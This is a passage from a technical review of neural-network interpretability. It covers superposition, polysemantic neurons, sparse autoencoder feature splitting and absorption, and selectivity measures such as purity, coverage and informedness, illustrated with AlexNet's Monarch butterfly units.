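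The percentages probably won't carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge as a serious weakness that the ReLU on the model's hidden layer doesn't help with the task, so a network will learn to bypass it if it can. They also observe that clean neurons are fairly common in some image networks but seem rare in large language models. This fits the theory, since most things a text can mention are absent from most texts, but it doesn't test the theory, because nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model or of how often each is active.

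### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on this sharing. If *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, including its length, the feature's capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, or one whole dimension. In the 120° arrangement, each feature overlaps each of the others by −0.5, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and the total can never be higher than that. Each feature in a pair of opposite directions has a capacity of one half, and each feature in a regular pentagon has two fifths.

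A network has limited capacity to divide among features. In the best allocation, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions would not reduce the network's error. Some features are important enough to get a whole dimension each, while others matter too little to get any capacity.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features. The weight *v*ᵢ measures the importance of feature *i*. The other quantity that matters is the kurtosis *k*, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For *k* above 3, the best capacity is

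*C*ᵢ = [(*k* − 1)·*v*ᵢ/λ − 2] / (*k* − 3)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The cut-off λ depends on how many dimensions are available. For example, features that are zero 90% of the time and otherwise spread evenly around zero have a kurtosis of 18. If λ is 1, a feature of importance 1.5 gets a whole dimension, one of importance 0.5 gets 0.43 of a dimension, and one of importance 0.1 gets nothing. Features share dimensions if their importance lies between about 0.12 and 1. If they are active only 1% of the time, the range widens to between about 0.01 and 1. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, nothing is shared, and the most important features get one dimension each until there are none left.

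This would explain why specialised and mixed units can exist side by side, but a feature with a capacity of 1, which has a whole dimension to itself, can still be spread over several neurons. This is because the output of this network depends only on the sum of its squared activations, which stays the same if all the feature directions rotate together.

Whether an important feature gets a dimension to itself also depends on the model. Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the model of Elhage and colleagues, and found that one feature could be orders of magnitude more important than the rest and still share its dimension. This never happened in Scherlis and colleagues' own model.

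### Features that occur together

Many of these toy models treat features as independent, but real concepts often occur together, as dogs and leads do. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) on networks with correlated features. Overlap can help these networks recover the features, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. The networks arrange related features in clusters or circles. Hinton and colleagues made much the same point about overlap 40 years earlier, using the example of chimpanzees and gorillas.

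The width a layer needs depends more on how many features are active at once than on the total number of features. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover any combination of *k* active features out of *d*. For a fixed error, the required width grows almost as fast as *k*² but only with the logarithm of *d*. A layer can therefore hold many more rare features with little extra width, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width it needs. The result covers worst-case inputs and readouts without an activation function, so a real layer may need less width.

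By this reasoning, a concept is more likely to have its own unit or direction if it occurs often, matters a lot to the task and appears alongside many other concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

Co-occurrence can favour specialised neurons but have the opposite effect on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, where only a few should be active at once. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that latents become polysemantic when features frequently occur together, even if the features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 70% of inputs occur together in 49% of them. Using one latent for both means one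 fewer active latent in almost half of inputs.

### Polysemantic units by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them for every feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) studied such networks. Because the weights are random before training, two features may start out closest to the same neuron. A training penalty that favours sparse activity, or noise in the activations, can then keep them there.

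Such coincidences are common. If 1,000 features each start out closest to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 500 pairs of features will share a neuron. With 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs still will. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of these collisions can produce polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. The mixing does not harm the network's performance if the two features never occur in the same input, so it is probably less likely to last between features that often appear together.

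Lecomte and colleagues offer this as a second explanation, which can hold alongside superposition. Researchers often infer from a polysemantic neuron that the network has too few dimensions for its features, but the neuron is not evidence of this, because chance or a rotation could have produced the same responses. Shi and colleagues observe that to demonstrate superposition, researchers need to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

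Some neurons may also appear to mix concepts only because the texts that activate them share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of polysemantic neurons did not check for this. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" could seem to combine two concepts because it fires on texts about both river banks and savings banks.

A similar caution applies to a result in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. In the language model GPT-2, the 30% of neurons most active for positive IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active for negative ones. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 30%, so the two classes share more neurons than chance would predict. But both classes are film reviews, so neurons that respond to film vocabulary would be active for both. The overlap therefore doesn't show that any neuron combines unrelated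 concepts.

### Freiesleben's argument

Drawing on the philosophy of science, Freiesleben sets two conditions for representing a concept, co-activation and functional role, which apply to any part of any model. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the variable *m* represents mass because a larger *m* leads to a larger predicted pull. Similarly, part of a network would represent addition if it was active whenever the network added and the network could no longer add if that part were removed.

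Neither condition has to hold perfectly. Freiesleben calls perfect representation "clearly the exception" and says that models usually represent things only approximately, so a unit that misses a few dogs could still represent "dog". He objects that the units researchers have proposed fall far short of both conditions.

He is especially critical of pictures generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. They change with the random starting point and the exact objective, and people who expect to see a familiar concept in them tend to find one. He considers Network Dissection more systematic but finds its results weak. Even the best examples had an IoU of only 30%. In ResNet, which Network Dissection's developers called the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units had an IoU above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts matched any unit.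 Up to 37 units matched "airplane". He also argues that removing such units has too little effect for them to have the right functional role, and that networks can perform well after training that suppresses selectivity.

Freiesleben concludes in his abstract that the evidence indicates that networks do not represent human concepts in individual units. However, much of his argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that they do. If generated pictures are unreliable, they are poor evidence for or against the existence of a cat unit. Freiesleben also says that a decisive answer needs more evidence.

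Some of his points count against single-unit coding, though not equally. The 37 airplane units are evidence against exactly one unit per concept, but redundant grandmother cells would produce the same result. The low match rate is stronger evidence, because Network Dissection tests every unit in a layer and could have found more matches. Even so, a concept without a matching unit may be spread across many units, or the network may never have learned it.

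The claim that a concept is spread across many units has to meet the same standard as the claim that a single unit represents it. Freiesleben allows a "part" of a model to be a combination of smaller parts, so a pattern over a hundred units represents "dog" only if it is active for dogs and plays the right role in the model's predictions. Failing to find a dog unit does not show that such a pattern exists.

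An exhaustive search capable of finding specialised units would provide better evidence against them if it found none. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* reports such a search in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The search used emergency-department records to compare all 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers, with diagnostic codes. Most neurons had little association with any particular code. The highest selectivity score was 0.73, where 1 would mean that a neuron's measured association was entirely with one code, so the search found no grandmother cells. However, it could detect only neurons that matched a diagnosis, so it would have missed one that specialised in something else, such as a dangerously high heart rate.

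## The case that specialised units exist but must be extracted

A network can represent concepts separately even if none of its neurons specialises in one. In the 120° arrangement of three features in two dimensions, rotating all the directions by 60° gives a neuron a purity of about one half. But the readout for A, treated as a unit, fires only when A is present, and it misses A only when B and C are also present. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the readout has a purity of 1 and a coverage of 99.99%.

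People who hold the third view therefore look for specialised directions, which need not line up with neurons. This is difficult because nobody knows the directions in advance.

Some methods start from one mixed neuron and split it. O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) take the pictures that activate a neuron most, group those that produce similar activations across the whole layer, and derive a direction, called a concept vector, from each group. PURE (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) groups the pictures by the lower-layer units that drove the neuron's response, then treats the neuron as several virtual neurons, one for each group. A neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars could become a cat unit and a car unit. Both methods begin with a neuron's strongest responses, so they are better suited to separating those responses than to finding every picture of a cat. Sparse autoencoders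 instead search a whole layer at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns the activations *a* of one layer into a longer list of numbers *f*, the latents. The decoder then uses the latents to rebuild the activations:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

Training sets the weights *W* and the offsets *b*, and leaves the original network unchanged. Each latent has its own encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and its own decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The latents usually far outnumber the layer's dimensions. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model whose layers have 768 dimensions.

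With so many latents, there are many ways to rebuild the same activations. Training chooses between them by adding a penalty for activity to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. The decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some designs, such as TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the most active latents. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

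The 120° arrangement shows why sparsity should favour one concept per latent. When only B is present, the two neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder whose latents point in both directions along each neuron axis can reconstruct these with two latents, active at 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. An autoencoder with a latent pointing along B needs only that latent, active at 1, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the sparsity penalty favours the latent for B.

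However, the penalty favours short descriptions, and the shortest description does not always have one latent per concept. When A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. Separate latents for A and B would incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for the combination would incur only λ. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents that activates only one per input. It could reconstruct every input perfectly without explaining any of them, because each latent could stand for one particular pattern of activations.

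Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested when the method works. They trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features set at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latents for those two features no longer matched them perfectly.

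### Splitting a concept into narrower ones

Chanin and colleagues then studied a concept whose labels are easy to check, the first letter of a token. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight a layer's activations.

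In one autoencoder, latent 7112 responded to tokens starting with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 to tokens starting with a capital "L". Researchers call this feature splitting. Each latent has low coverage of "starts with L", but most of the shortfall disappears when the label is narrowed, for example to "starts with a capital L" for latent 7657.

To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines purity and coverage, and equals 1 only if both equal 1. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08. Splits were more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents.

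Splitting can also come from the shape of a concept. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that some concepts seem to occupy several dimensions. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring. If only one latent can be active at a time, an autoencoder needs 32 directions to come within 10% of every point on a circle, and 63 to come within 5%. If two can be active at once, three directions can fit the circle exactly.

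Even then, the penalty favours extra directions. With latents along two axes at right angles, the penalty for a unit-length point halfway between them is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 times λ. With a latent pointing at it, the penalty is λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for autoencoders with the penalty above, though not for TopK designs.

### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

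Chanin and colleagues describe a more troublesome failure, which they call feature absorption. In one autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fired instead, and it responded to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

The model still treated "short" as starting with S. Latent 1085's decoder direction had a small component along the "starts with S" probe direction, about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S tokens, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

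Chanin and colleagues checked this by ablation. They asked the model for the first letter of "short", switched off one latent at a time, and measured the model's output score for S minus the average for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085, the latent for the word "short", lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they first removed the S component from latent 1085, switching it off had little effect, so for "short" the information about the letter came from the latent for the word.

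The sparsity penalty explains why. In the small experiment with four features, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs. The specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. If the general feature is "starts with S" and the specific one is the word "short", the autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly in two ways.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents: "S", "short" | Absorption: "S", "short" |
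|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S, but is not "short" | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average penalty (in units of λ) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the absorption column, the encoder weights of the S latent subtract the "short" direction from the S direction, so the S latent does not fire on "short". The decoder direction of the "short" latent is the sum of the two directions, which restores the missing S. Reconstruction is as good as before, with one latent active on "short" instead of two. The S latent keeps its purity of 1, but its coverage drops to 80%.

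Absorption can also be partial. Let δ be its degree, from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the average penalty, in units of λ, is

*p*(both features) × (2 − δ) + *p*(general feature alone)

This falls steadily as δ rises, so full absorption is always best within this family of solutions. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and always equally strong. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent did not always switch off completely. The latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and 0 when the general feature was at three quarters of its full strength. Coverage then depends on whether the threshold for firing is below 0.22.

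The same reasoning applies to any general concept with specific cases, such as "mammal" and "pig". If every common word starting with S had its own latent, and each absorbed the letter, the S latent would fire only on the remaining rare words. Wider autoencoders can give more words their own latents, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in them.

The gaps are easy to overlook because the inputs that activate latent 6510 most would all start with S. To find the missing word, one has to collect tokens that start with S instead and check whether the latent fires on each.

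### Few or many active latents

Like Gale and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues call purity "precision" and coverage "recall". The ready-made autoencoders with few active latents tended to have letter latents with high purity and low coverage, and those with many tended to have the reverse.

Part of this follows from the two-by-two table, since a unit's coverage cannot exceed its firing rate divided by the concept's prevalence. The average latent's firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. In the autoencoder that contains latent 6510, 59 of 16,384 latents are active on a typical token, so the average latent fires on 0.36% of tokens. A latent for a common first letter would have to fire far more often. The fewer latents an autoencoder can activate, the more it gains by using latents for single words to represent the letter instead.

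The best compromise was an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half, but it varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best with the fewest active latents. No autoencoder matched the linear probes at any setting, which suggests that the model holds better information about first letters than any single latent provides.

### How SAEBench scores absorption

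To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. One other latent also had to point at least slightly along the probe direction and have by far the largest effect when switched off. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

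They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of ready-made ones, and think the rate they measured is probably too low. Their metric leaves out tokens on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the information about the letter to a later position in the text.

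Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a measurement that works in every layer. For each token the probe gets right, let *M* be the amount of the probe direction that the main latents add to the reconstruction, and *O* the amount that other latents add. If the main latents add less than the original activations contain, the token's score is

absorption = *O* / (*O* + *M*)

and otherwise it is 0. If the main latents add 0.6 and the others 0.3, for instance, the score is 0.33, whereas the stricter count would ignore the token because a main latent is active. *SAEBench* averages the scores over all the tokens and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

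This score differs from coverage because a latent that fires weakly on every token starting with S has full coverage at a threshold of zero but may still have a high absorption score. The default settings also count any latent that adds a little of the probe direction, so some of the measured absorption may come from accidental overlaps between unrelated directions.

Karvonen and colleagues applied this score and seven other measures to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design had the least absorption, although it rebuilt the activations less accurately than several others. It divides the latents into nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512, and trains each group to rebuild the activations without the rest. If "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" is not, that group has to represent the S in "short" without the "short" latent,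 so its reconstruction error rises if "starts with S" stays inactive on that word.

Karvonen and colleagues reported that such hierarchical designs did 30–40% better on absorption and one other measure. Absorption got worse with more latents in all the designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. But autoencoders with more latents generally scored better on reconstruction and on how well a language model could predict a latent's firing from a short description. A researcher who relied on those two measures would therefore choose the larger autoencoders, which have more absorption.

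### Testing latents against known features

In a language model, a latent that seems to miss a concept might be responding to something slightly different from the human label. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, rule this out by generating activations from features they chose. Each of the benchmark's 16,384 features is a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. The most common feature fires with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is. On average, 34 features are present at once.

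They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples and varied L0 from 15 to 45. For each latent, they found the feature whose direction was closest to its decoder direction and measured the latent's precision and recall in detecting that feature. Precision again measures purity, and recall measures coverage.

| Design | How it limits activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Strongest latents in a batch, with nested groups | Best F1, about 0.88 at its peak; poor reconstruction |
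| BatchTopK | Strongest latents in a batch | F1 below Matryoshka |
| JumpReLU | Penalty and a learned threshold for each latent | Slightly below BatchTopK at high L0 |
| Standard | Penalty on total activation | Poor on all measures in a version with deeper hierarchies |
| Matching Pursuit | Picks latents one after another | Best reconstruction; poor F1 |

Increasing the number of active latents again raised coverage and lowered purity. Since the labels here are correct by construction, this trade-off cannot come only from a mismatch between latents and human concepts.

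An F1 of 0.88 is well short of perfect specialisation. If purity and coverage are equal, about one firing in eight is a false alarm, and the latent misses about one in eight occurrences of its feature. If purity is perfect, coverage is only 79%. The average also leaves out features with no latent of their own, which make up at least three quarters of the total because there are only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

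The Matching Pursuit result shows that reconstruction can be a misleading way to judge latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations better, but their F1 fell because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi's 2026 design, SASA, is meant to reduce splitting and absorption by letting a group of latents share one concept. It limits how many groups are active rather than how many single latents, so a group counts once however many of its directions are used. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 latents of a standard autoencoder for their responses to month names. The 12 that contributed most to representing the months supplied only 28% of the total activation. SASA had 8 groups selected for these responses, and the top 2 supplied 67%. These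 figures measure how concentrated the response to months is, rather than absorption itself.

Dalili and Mahdavi also report less absorption than in standard autoencoders for both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2, where they compared the designs at matched budgets, reconstruction was worse. The reduction in absorption comes partly from changing what counts as a unit. The overall strength of a group might be a good detector for "month", but "March" would be a position within the group, with no unit of its own.

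### Are latents better than ordinary neurons?

Extracting latents is worthwhile only if they are more specialised than the units a network already has. *SAEBench* compares the two on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a text or a person's profession from a biography. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. They did the same with the raw channels of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to. The raw channels reached an accuracy of 0.65, and each autoencoder's latents did significantly better.

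An autoencoder offers more units to choose from, which could give it an advantage. That is probably not the main reason for the gap, because autoencoders with 4,000 and 65,000 latents had similar scores. A bigger problem is that the latents were compared with residual stream channels. No activation function acts on these channels one by one, so concepts lack a major reason to line up with single channels. Hidden-layer neurons do have an activation function, and units of that kind beat random mixtures in Network Dissection's rotation test, so the result is weak evidence about whether latents would beat hidden-layer neurons.

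Extraction could produce worse units where neurons are already specialised. Suppose each feature in the experiment with four features at right angles had its own neuron. The neuron for the general feature would have 100% coverage. The autoencoder would replace it with a latent that has 80% coverage, because the sparsity penalty depends on which features occur together, not on how specialised the neurons were.

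In *SynthSAEBench*, linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average purity of 0.980, a coverage of 0.968 and an F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Each probe is a single direction with a threshold, which is the kind of unit the third view predicts. Unlike the autoencoders, the probes had labels for every feature and a threshold tuned to each one, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results show that highly specialised units can exist in a layer with 21 times as many features as dimensions, and that current autoencoders do not fully recover them. However, every feature in this benchmark is a direction by design, and a language model may represent some concepts in other forms.

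## Why purity and coverage give opposite verdicts on the same unit

Zhou and colleagues' test for object detectors penalises only false alarms among a unit's strongest responses, while Bowers and colleagues' localist test also penalises misses. The two tests can therefore give opposite results for the same unit. One unit in the image classifier AlexNet is a nearly perfect detector of Monarch butterflies by Zhou's test but badly fails Bowers's.

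### A pass-or-fail test and its graded version

The localist test requires a unit to separate one class completely from all the others, so a near miss and a complete failure get the same result. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures of dogs. If 999 of them activate a unit more strongly than any non-dog picture does, but the last activates it less than a picture of a wolf, the unit fails, just as a unit that responds at random would.

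Gale, Blything and colleagues used a graded version in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019). They counted the pictures of a class that activated a unit more strongly than any picture from another class, then divided by the number of pictures in the class. This gives the unit's coverage at perfect purity. A localist unit scores 1, the near miss scores 0.999, and a unit that responds at random scores close to 0.

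AlexNet's output layer shows why the degree is more informative. It has 1,000 units, each trained to respond to a single ImageNet class, so these should be detectors if any units are. Yet few or none passed the localist test (the paper gives 10% in one place and none in another). Their average coverage at perfect purity was about 80%, and the goldfinch unit reached 95.2%. The hidden-layer averages were below 0.25%. Both groups fail the localist test, although their average scores differ by a factor of more than 300.

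The graded score still depends heavily on the picture from outside the class that activates the unit most strongly. If one wolf picture activated a unit more strongly than all 1,000 dog pictures, coverage at perfect purity would be 0, even if the unit did not respond to any other picture. Lowering the threshold slightly to include all the dogs would give the same unit a coverage of 1 and a purity of 0.999.

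AlexNet's goldfinch unit is a similar case when measured just before the last step, which turns the output scores into probabilities. Its coverage at perfect purity is only 8.4%, even though almost all goldfinch pictures activate it more than most other pictures do. Gale and colleagues (2020) added a version of this coverage measure that allows 5% of the pictures above the threshold to be false alarms.

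The score also gets stricter as the test set grows, since extra pictures from other classes can lower it but never raise it. A letter unit in Bowers's recurrent network had to respond more strongly to its letter than to 900 words without it, while a unit in AlexNet is tested against about 720,000 pictures. Some of the gap between the two networks may therefore come from the difference in test size.

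### How the threshold limits both scores

Purity and coverage both depend on how often the unit fires. As the two-by-two table showed, each gives the share of all inputs that are hits when multiplied by the right frequency, so

purity × firing rate = coverage × prevalence

Neither purity nor coverage can exceed 1, which gives each of them a ceiling:

coverage ≤ firing rate / prevalence

purity ≤ prevalence / firing rate

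A unit that fires more rarely than the concept occurs cannot cover it, and a unit that fires more often cannot be pure.

| How often the unit fires, compared with the concept | Highest possible purity | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth as often | 100% | 5% |
| Half as often | 100% | 50% |
| Equally often | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as often | 50% | 100% |
| 50 times as often | 2% | 100% |

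The equation also fixes the ratio between the scores. If a unit fires one twentieth as often as the concept occurs, its coverage is one twentieth of its purity, however well the unit matches the concept. At a single threshold, coverage adds no new evidence about the unit because we can calculate it from the purity and the two frequencies, but scores at other thresholds do add evidence.

### Several measures applied to AlexNet

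Researchers have studied AlexNet's units with many different measures, although the network dates from 2012 and is far smaller than current models. For the 2020 study, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. The network as a whole therefore recognised every picture in this set, including those that a given unit missed.

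They tested 233 of the 256 channels in conv5, the last convolutional layer. In the next two hidden layers, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each, they tested 2,738 and 2,239 units. To approximate Zhou's measure, they took the 60 pictures that activated each unit most and found the largest share belonging to one ImageNet class.

Another of their measures was class-conditional mean selectivity, which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018. If μ_A is a unit's average activation for pictures of class A, and μ_other its average for all other pictures, the score is

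selectivity = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

A score of 0 means the averages are equal, and a score of 1 means the unit does not activate for any other class. A score of 0.9 means the average for the class is 19 times the average for the rest.

The 2019 paper gives the average scores for each layer, with purity measured on the top 100 pictures instead of the top 60.

| Layer | Coverage at perfect purity | Purity in the top 100 | Class-conditional mean selectivity |
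|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| fc6 | below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| fc7 | below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.85 |

A researcher could conclude from the last column that most units in fc6 and fc7 are highly specialised, and from the first that hardly any are. In fc7, 1,487 units (about two thirds of those tested) had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a purity above 0.9. No hidden unit was localist. Martin also found, across a wide variety of models, that commonly used selectivity measures bunch units together near the bottom or the top of the scale.

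The highest coverage at perfect purity in any hidden unit was 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which responds to Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues give its purity as 0.97. The two numbers are consistent if the purity comes from the top 100 pictures, but not if it comes from the top 60. The test set has 1,241 Monarchs, so a coverage of 0.08 means that about 99 of them activated the unit more than any non-Monarch picture did. The top 60 would therefore all be Monarchs, and the purity would be 1.

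### What an average leaves out

Class-conditional mean selectivity measures neither purity nor coverage, and Gale and colleagues showed in 2019 how much it can differ from both. In one of their invented examples, a unit responds to a single picture from a class of 100 and to nothing else. Its mean selectivity is 1, the same as if it responded to all 100. In another, a unit responds strongly to every class but slightly more to one, with an activation of, for example, 0.88 for that class and 0.78 for the rest. This unit is localist, but its mean selectivity is only 0.06.

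The measure also fails to single out one class. Gale and colleagues found that units in fc7 scored 0.85 on average for their best class and 0.83 for their second-best. Unit fc7.0 scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but among the pictures that activated it most strongly, the most common class was "orangutan", at 14%. A likely reason is that many units are inactive for most pictures, so the average for the other classes is close to zero and several classes can have averages many times higher.

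A unit can have high mean selectivity and zero purity. In the 2020 study, Gale and colleagues examined units that Network Dissection had rated as the best bus detectors in two networks from 2014, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. One unit, in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, had an average activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other pictures, which gives a mean selectivity of 0.52. Yet none of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed a bus, so its purity was 0. The best of the three bus units they plotted, from VGG-16, had a mean selectivity of 0.82 and a purity of 0.53. Purity can therefore make a unit look worse than other measures do, as well as better.

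Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers grids of 100 pictures, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of output units, but for only 4% of units in conv5 and 3% in fc6. When viewers agreed on an object, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in 95% of cases for output units, 34% for conv5 and 23% for fc6. Generated pictures show only what activates a unit very strongly, so even a clear picture doesn't show which members of a class fail to activate it.

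### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues' main example is unit fc6.1199. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. Dividing 59 by 60 gives a purity of 0.98, and dividing 59 by the 1,241 Monarch pictures in the test set gives a coverage of 0.05.

A perfect Monarch detector would also have a coverage of 0.05 at this threshold, because 60 pictures cannot include more than 60 Monarchs. So the low coverage is not evidence against the unit. The high purity is good evidence, but only about the unit's strongest responses.

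Lowering the activation threshold includes more monarchs, because they are spread over the unit's whole range of activations, with an average of 39.2 and a maximum of 95. The activation is exactly 0 for 72 of them. Across the whole test set, 596,734 pictures have an activation of 0, and the other 124,802 activate the unit at least slightly.

The table compares the unit's scores at several thresholds with the highest scores any unit could get at those thresholds. The third row is an illustration consistent with the unit's published informedness of 0.82.

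| Threshold | Pictures that fire the unit | Monarchs among them | Purity (highest possible) | Coverage (highest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strongest | 60 | 59 | 0.98 (1) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| 100 strongest | 100 | 95 | 0.95 (1) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Illustration | about 58,700 | about 1,120 | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.90 (1) |
| Any activation above 0 | 124,802 | 1,169 | 0.009 (0.010) | 0.94 (1) |

In every row, the lower of the two scores is close to its ceiling. The unit can look very poor if someone quotes only the coverage from the first row and the purity from the last, or excellent if they quote only the other two scores from those rows.

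A fairer threshold would let the unit fire on 1,241 pictures, the number that show Monarchs, because a perfect unit could score 1 on both measures only at that threshold. Gale and colleagues suggest that one reasonable definition of an object detector is a unit with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at the same threshold. Under this definition, purity and coverage would both have to exceed 0.5, so a Monarch detector would have to fire on between about 620 and 2,480 pictures.

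The table has no thresholds in that range, so it can't show whether fc6.1199 meets the definition. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit is not a Monarch detector because Monarchs appear at every level of activation, including zero. They suggest it responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

### Informedness and rare concepts

Informedness takes both kinds of error into account. It is the share of pictures in the class that fire the unit, minus the share of all other pictures that fire it:

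informedness = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The first fraction is coverage, and the second is usually called the false alarm rate. A unit that fires at random has an average informedness of 0, and a perfect unit reaches 1. Gale and colleagues tried every class and threshold for each unit and kept the highest score. Unit fc6.1199 scored 0.82, and the best unit, which also responded to Monarchs, scored 0.91.

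A unit can reach these high scores with very low purity. In the illustration, the unit fires on 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other pictures, which gives an informedness of 0.82. But the test set has 580 other pictures for every Monarch, so the unit produces about 57,600 false alarms and about 1,120 hits. Its purity is 1.9%, which is still 11 times the chance level of 0.17%.

If half the pictures were Monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would have a purity of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.08), or 92%. Its coverage and informedness would stay the same. A purity measured on one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another where the concept is more or less common.

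Gale and colleagues report that the unit with an informedness of 0.91 has a false alarm rate above 99%. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the share of pictures firing the unit that are not Monarchs, which is 1 minus purity. Their methods define the false alarm rate differently, as the share of pictures from other classes that fire the unit. Coverage is at most 1, so an informedness of 0.91 limits that rate to 9%. The accepted manuscript of the journal article labels the plotted results "False alarm proportion" but still gives the figure as over 99%.

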